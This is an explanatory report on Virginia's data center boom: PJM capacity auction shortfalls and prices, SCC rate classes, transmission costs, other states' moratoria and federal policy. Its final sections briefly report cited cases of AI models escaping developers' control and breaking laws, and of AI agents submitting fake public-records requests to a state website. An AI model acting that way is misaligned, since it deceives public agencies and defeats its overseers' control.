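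Who should pay for transmission lines is also disputed. Dominion used to spread transmission costs across its customer base, including customers who gained nothing from a new line to a data center. But it would have built some lines even without data centers. Mark Christie, a former chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM, told Trellis that spending on transmission, distribution and power plants is driving up bills "not just in Virginia, but everywhere". Part of that spending replaces old equipment. Virginia's electricity rates rose by 36 percent in five years, according to Spanberger's March order, but that figure does not show how much of the increase data centers caused.

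### The capacity auction

PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, and customers bear the cost. To decide how much capacity to buy, it adds a reserve to its forecast of peak load, then adjusts for some plants being out of action when the grid needs them most. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* makes both adjustments by multiplying the forecast peak by a single factor. For the year starting in June 2028, a forecast peak of about 165,950 MW and a factor of 0.9401 gave a requirement of 156,013 MW.

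The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's requirement, and the previous one fell about 6,500 MW short. They are the first two auctions in PJM's history to leave the whole region below its requirement, according to PJM (2026). PJM will have reserves of 14.7 percent above the forecast peak instead of its target of 20 percent. This raises the risk of a shortage above its standard of one in ten years, but does not make blackouts certain.

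Every plant that sells in the auction gets the same price, so a shortage makes all capacity more expensive. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for the year after, and it has been at a legal cap in the three auctions since, most recently $325. The total value of the capacity sold rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion over the same period, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

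Joseph Bowring heads Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's market. He attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the latest capacity auction's costs to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, to data centers.

In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in capacity costs to data centers, about $6.2 billion of it for data centers that had not been built but might open in time, Utility Dive reported. PJM buys capacity for the load it expects, so an inflated forecast can raise bills even if no one builds a power plant to meet it.

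The monitor's percentages estimate how much less customers would have paid without the data centers, not the data centers' share of the blame. Supply has fallen too. PJM counted about 214,100 MW of capacity for 2021–22, including imports, and about 202,300 MW for 2028–29. *Power grid auction falls short of meeting 2028-29 energy needs* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Dominion pointed to the retirement of fossil-fuel plants when it commented on the latest shortfall. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the previous shortfall to both data centers and supply chain problems. The price would probably have been lower if demand had grown less or supply had held up. A similar calculation for plant retirements might also give a large percentage, and the two could add up to more than 100.

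High prices have so far attracted little new supply, with new plants and upgrades to old ones providing only 525 MW in the latest auction. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) found that investors are holding back because they can't tell how much data center load will appear or how PJM will change its rules. The price cap may also discourage them. PJM estimates that without the cap the price would have reached $554.72 and the total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher, yet the auction would have secured only 77 MW more. The cap was a good deal for customers in that auction, which was held less than two years before the plants had to be ready, but it could be a worse deal over a decade if it keeps companies from building.

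The effect on Virginia households is smaller than these totals suggest. Dominion owns more than 20 GW of power plants, and their auction revenue offsets much of what the utility pays for capacity. PJM makes the same point about any utility that supplies itself. But as data centers use more power, Dominion needs more capacity than it owns, and it has to build the difference or buy it at the market price.

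Bowring wants to take data centers out of the main auction. Data centers would contract for their own power plants, and PJM would hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that could not. Other customers would then no longer pay for capacity bought for data centers that never opened. PJM has chosen a narrower plan, a special purchase to cover the shortfall, which it intended to make in September 2026. According to Howland, PJM said the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from having costs shifted onto them.

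### What the SCC has changed

In Virginia that job falls mostly to the SCC. Its November 2025 order on Dominion's rates created a separate class, GS-5, for customers that need 25 MW or more and use it steadily. From January 2027 they must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation, even if they use less. A data center that reserved 100 MW and drew 40 would pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution capacity and 60 MW of generation.

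These terms make speculation more expensive and reduce but don't eliminate the cost a failed project leaves behind. Up to 40 percent of the reserved generation has no guaranteed payment, and a gas plant can last more than twice as long as the contract. Developers who hold only an engineering or construction letter have not yet committed to the minimum payments. The new class also doesn't affect the price PJM's auction sets for everyone.

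In the summer of 2026, the SCC ordered Dominion to bill large customers directly for transmission lines that serve their facilities (Williams 2026, *Virginia Data Centers Must Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure*). Months earlier, the legislature had defeated two bills on the same costs, HB658 and SB339. Twenty legislators backed the administration's request to the SCC.

The governor's office expects the order to save other customers hundreds of millions of dollars, but its announcement gave no detailed calculation and did not identify the projects affected, according to FOX 5 DC. A saving of $500 million would come to about $180 for each of Dominion's 2.8 million customers, over a period the office did not specify.

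The order covers lines built exclusively for large customers. That condition is clear enough for a short line from a substation to one campus, but much less clear for a high-voltage line that feeds a dozen data centers and also strengthens the supply to nearby towns. Dominion may need such a line only because of the data centers, even though the line also serves others. Depending on how the SCC interprets the order, other customers could still pay a large part of the cost.

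### Whether data centers could lower other people's bills

Supporters of growth reasonably respond that much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to maintain its lines and pay off its plants however much power it sells. A large new customer shares that cost. Data centers are unusually well suited to this because they keep drawing power when much of the system would otherwise sit idle.

Whether rates rise or fall depends on what the new supply costs. Suppose a hypothetical utility spends $10 billion a year to deliver 100 TWh, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and data centers then add 50 TWh. If supplying them costs another $4 billion, the average falls to 9.3 cents and everyone gains. If it costs another $7 billion, the average rises to 11.3 cents. At $5 billion, the average stays the same. With a separate rate class for data centers, the SCC can assign them the whole $7 billion and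 leave everyone else at 10 cents.

JLARC's 2024 study found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service under the rates at the time, which contradicts the claim that households had been subsidizing them through Dominion's rates. But it also estimated that data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. Having divided costs fairly in the past does little to protect households if the new plants and lines are much more expensive than the old ones.

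The strongest evidence would be a comparison of what GS-5 customers pay with what Dominion spends to serve them, including a fair part of the shared lines and of any increase in capacity prices. Dominion will also have to show how much of their reserved power these customers draw. The SCC will have little of this evidence when it sets rates for 2028, because the class will be only a few months old when that review begins. By then Dominion will probably have asked to build some of the 9 GW of gas plants.

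## Other states, federal policy and the effect on AI

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* promises to "lead the nation and this industry" in setting standards for them. If other states follow, Virginia's decisions will matter beyond its borders, but similar laws elsewhere don't prove that Virginia influenced them. A state might copy a Virginia law or restrict data centers because of what it has seen happen in Loudoun County. It might also pass the same law only because of its own rising electricity bills and angry residents.

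### Whether other states follow Virginia

The order of events is some help in telling these apart.

| Date | State | Measure | Size of project | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Virginia | Separate rate class | 25 MW or more | Starts January 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Virginia | State review (HB155) | Over 25 MW | Defeated |
| April 2026 | Maine | Moratorium | Over 20 MW | Vetoed |
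| July 14, 2026 | New York | One-year moratorium | Over 50 MW | In force |
| August 18, 2026 | Pennsylvania | Conditions on permits | Over 25 MW | In force |
| September 18, 2026 | Virginia | No faster permits (Executive Order 22) | 25 MW or more | In force |
| October 2026 | Virginia | Three-year moratorium (SB 843) | New data centers | Filed for 2027 |

Pennsylvania's order is the closest match to Virginia's policies. Both governors' orders stop state agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements, end faster permits for large data centers, promise guidance for local governments and call for a review of the combined effects of backup generators. Pennsylvania's order came a month earlier, so if anything, Virginia seems to have followed Pennsylvania. Governor Josh Shapiro may have taken the 25 MW threshold from Virginia, where the SCC and HB155 had already used it. But he first announced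 the requirements on February 3, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026), and the order's stated reason is the rise in PJM's capacity prices.

Pennsylvania also asks more of developers. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) describes a template agreement under which a developer must build or buy enough new capacity to meet the project's full peak demand, and pay for any grid upgrades the project causes. An operator that breaks the main energy terms could owe $25,000 to $100,000 per MW a day, or up to $10 million a day for a 100 MW data center, although each developer can negotiate the amounts. Developers who don't sign can still apply for permits, but they lose the state's guaranteed timetable and the sales tax exemption. Virginia's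 legislature refused to attach even clean-energy standards to its own exemption. Governor Shapiro made Pennsylvania's changes without legislation, and DLA Piper warns that they may be open to legal challenge.

Utilities in Virginia and Pennsylvania both depend on PJM's capacity auction, so data centers in Loudoun County help raise electric bills in Philadelphia. In that sense, Pennsylvania's order is partly a reaction to Virginia's growth, whether or not Pennsylvania officials studied Virginia's laws. Maine and New York are outside PJM, so the shared auction can't explain what they did.

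Maine's legislature approved a data center moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026) described the plan as a pause while officials studied the effects on the grid and communities. New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June, according to Dalban's *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul then ordered a pause in July, making New York the first state to impose one. More than 12 GW of large projects, not all of them data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). By December, lawmakers who thought the pause was too weak were sending Hochul a stricter bill, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data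 Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

*‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that supporters of the AI industry worried that New York, not Virginia, would embolden Democrats elsewhere. *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Virginia's SB 843 came three months after New York's pause. New York can't have been the bill's only inspiration, because HB1515 had proposed a pause in Virginia before Maine or New York acted.

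States were also reconsidering tax breaks before Virginia's 2026 fight. Georgia's legislature voted to suspend its exemption in 2024 and Ohio's voted to repeal its exemption in 2025, but both governors vetoed the changes. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted state and federal bills on data centers for an environmental justice group. About 32 percent of the bills in Bernard's 2025 review offered or increased incentives, compared with 11 percent of those in the 2026 legislatures. The 2025 review covers several years of bills, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks, but it is too large and widespread for Virginia to have caused it.

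Opponents have done best locally. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found in June that state restrictions were struggling to pass while towns were winning their fights against data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists the opponents' complaints as utility bills, water use and air pollution, much the same as in Virginia. The results somewhat overstate national opposition because measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already organized.

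Virginia faced these problems early and on a large scale, but there is little evidence that other states have copied its policies. The state's electricity tax, which Spanberger's office calls the first of its kind, will be a better test of its influence, because it took effect after most legislatures had finished for the year. If several states adopt a tax per kilowatt-hour in 2027, especially one with a similar rate or cap, they will probably have copied Virginia.

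### The federal case for speed

President Donald Trump's administration wants data centers built quickly because it sees AI as a race with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the leading country will gain economic and military advantages, and that the United States has let its electricity supply stagnate while China has rapidly expanded its grid. County boards will tend to approve too few data centers, because the neighbors get the noise and the power lines while any benefit to national security goes to the whole country.

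The Reform Coalition makes a similar argument for state oversight, based on effects outside the county. The administration's argument supports building in the United States more strongly than it supports building in Virginia, because a data center in Indiana serves the national purpose just as well if it can do the same work.

Trump's July 2025 order on permitting lets developers of AI data centers that need more than 100 MW apply for faster federal permits, according to FOX 4's *Roy files legislation to track data center water, power use*. The order directs agencies to find or create exclusions from detailed environmental review and makes some projects eligible for FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal permits for large infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Agencies must also review a project's power lines and gas plants at the same time as its other permits, which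 reduces the developer's risk, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan*. The order also offers financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* lists these forms of support and urges Congress to oversee them.

President Joe Biden began the use of federal land in January 2025, when he ordered the Energy and Defense departments to lease sites for gigawatt-scale data centers and clean power, according to MacKenzie in *Biden Signs Data Center Executive Order*. Trump kept the idea but dropped Biden's climate and diversity conditions. The Energy Department then chose four sites outside Virginia, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

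In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to set rules for customers that draw more than 20 MW and connect directly to interstate transmission lines. States and utilities have usually handled such connections. A common federal rule could shorten the wait for power, which in Virginia may be a bigger obstacle than any federal permit.

### What Washington can override

Much of this doesn't affect the dispute in Virginia. Federal environmental review applies when a federal agency has to issue a permit, provide money or lease land. A developer building on private land in Loudoun may need little from the federal government beyond certain air or water permits, so faster federal reviews save little time. The project still needs a special exception from the county. On federal land, a county usually can't enforce its zoning.

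The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, and leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states. FERC therefore approves the rules of PJM's capacity auction and decides how much Dominion owes for regional transmission, while the SCC decides which of Dominion's customers pay those costs. FERC can also permit some power lines over a state's objection, in corridors that the Energy Department designates. Wright's request tests the boundary between federal and state authority because a data center connected to a high-voltage line is both a retail customer and a user of the interstate grid. A federal rule could govern the connection but would not require a county to allow the data center.

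Congress could take over more of these decisions by passing a law, but that would not necessarily speed construction. Lawmakers can evidently want more AI computing and still object to other electricity customers paying for it. In December, Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan introduced a bill for a federal permitting system that would require developers to cover the costs of their projects and let residents comment first (Edwards, 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*). The House had already voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*).

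Trump's order of December 11, 2025 concerns state laws on AI itself. It instructs the federal government to challenge "onerous" ones in court and withhold funds from states that pass them, which the Center for American Progress considers unconstitutional. It also calls for a national law to replace state AI rules, but directs officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Food & Water Watch's *Trump’s Latest Attack on Communities Facing Data Centers* (2025) describes the order as an attempt to intimidate states and localities, but accepts that it doesn't stop their campaigns against data centers.

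The threat affected Virginia's AI legislation. Cardinal News reported that a House committee postponed bills on companion chatbots and on health insurers' use of AI, partly to protect more than $800 million in federal broadband money. Senator Saddam Salim, who sponsored the insurance bill, thought colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly. In the same session, the legislature passed laws on data center noise and generators.

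### What Virginia's members of Congress propose

Most of the delegation's bills would make companies report more. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Giella wrongly presents as Virginia's own measure, is a federal bill that Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October 2026. It would require operators to report their ownership, energy and water use, and any costs that utilities could pass on to other customers, or face fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026). Representative Don Beyer is working with Nanette Barragán of California to require annual environmental reports for AI data centers above 50 MW (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, want standard methods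 for measuring energy and water use (South Asian Herald, *lawmakers push standards for data center energy use*).

Subramanyam's bill looks the most modest, but the other bills may not work without it. If each operator chose its own method, mandatory reports would be as hard to compare as the published counts of Virginia's data centers.

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, proposes to deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers that don't earn a Gold or Platinum rating for green building. Bonus depreciation lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. Deducting $1 billion of servers immediately reduces that year's federal tax by up to $210 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. The company would eventually get the same deductions anyway, so its gain is from having the money sooner. A separate bill in the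 package would deny bonus depreciation for the equipment in all AI data centers for five years and spend the proceeds on helping workers. If both passed, the rating would bring no tax advantage on servers until the five years were over.

Vindman's other bill, the Make Data Centers Pay Act, would make medium-sized and large data centers pay the full extra cost of supplying them with electricity. Who pays that cost is central to Virginia's argument over electricity bills, but dividing costs among retail customers is mainly the SCC's job, so the act would have to work through wholesale charges or extend federal power. None of these federal bills would block a data center because of its location. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

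### Whether limits slow AI or move it

If Virginia approves fewer data centers, AI companies will have less computing capacity only if they can't make up the difference elsewhere. They already train models in other states, and a bank with its databases in Ashburn could send requests to a model in Ohio. Cloud services are harder to move because providers expand next to their existing buildings. A halt would therefore probably affect ordinary cloud services most, inference for companies that keep their data in Virginia less, and model training least.

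Developers had good reason to look outside Virginia before anyone proposed a statewide halt. Dominion said in 2024 that the largest new projects might wait up to seven years for power. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company that chooses another state is avoiding Virginia's politics, its grid or its land prices. Nobody seems to have traced where developers built after Virginia localities turned them down. The Digital Gateway's two developers would be a useful case to follow.

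The computing at stake in the next few years is fairly small on a national scale. If SB 843 prevented three years of the growth that Dominion forecasts, at 568 MW a year, the loss would be about 1,700 MW, less than one and a half times the capacity of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. The actual loss would be smaller because companies could keep adding servers to existing buildings. More of the effect would come in the 2030s, when data centers approved during those three years would otherwise have been filling with servers.

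Restrictions in many states at once could have a larger effect. Fourteen legislatures had considered bills to restrict new data centers by July 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and each state that blocks them leaves developers fewer places with spare power. If AI companies are mainly short of chips, they can install the ones they have in states that still allow new data centers, and total computing capacity hardly changes. If they are mainly short of power, losing a site with a grid connection delays them. PJM's capacity shortfall suggests that power is scarce in Virginia's region, but companies can still build outside it.

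### A national halt and the risks of AI

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on AI data centers in December 2025. He wants to give democratic government time to catch up with the technology, and he worries about lost jobs, the power of a few very rich owners, and the possibility that people will lose control of AI. Moving a data center from Virginia to Indiana does nothing to address that last concern, while a national halt would at least rule out the easiest alternative sites.

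Data centers are also practical to regulate. They are large and slow to build, and Epoch AI can follow their construction by satellite. A government could limit data centers without predicting which future models will be dangerous, which is difficult even for the companies that make the models.

A halt on construction would leave existing computers running. An AI company could move chips from answering users to training, so its customers might notice the shortage before its researchers did. The halt would also block data centers that hold hospital records or run payrolls unless the law could separate them from AI, and one building often does both kinds of work. Under a more direct measure in Warner's package, the National Security Agency would lead mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. This requirement would apply wherever a company trained its model, but it would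 protect people only if the tests found the danger. It would not address harm a model caused inside the company before release.

The administration would mainly object that China would keep building. Supporters of a halt can answer that being first is worth little if nobody can control the result, and that the United States could use the time to seek an agreement with China. How convincing this is depends on how far ahead American companies are, whether such an agreement could be enforced, and how likely a disaster is. People who take the risk seriously disagree widely about its likelihood.

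Spanberger rejects bans on data centers but shares some of the concern about AI. In Executive Order 22, she cites companies' reports of foreign actors trying to use AI to build biological weapons, and of models that escaped their developers' control, broke laws and damaged other businesses. She also notes that industry leaders and employees have asked for rules that would slow development, and accuses the federal government of failing to act. *In New Letter, VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Urges Congress to Act* (lowkell, 2026) reports that she asked Congress to act four days later.

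The order creates an AI Task Force under three senior state officials, with a policy unit to support it, and keeps their work separate from data center approvals. None of the order's five headings for data centers covers what the computers are used for, so a company training a powerful model faces the same conditions as one storing photographs.

On October 23, Spanberger expanded the task force's work with a new directive, announced in Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026). It requires a statewide plan against AI-related cyberattacks and regular briefings with AI companies. Virginia will also work with universities and other states to assess the risks of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Spanberger pointed to a case in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted fake public-records requests on a Virginia Department of Education website.
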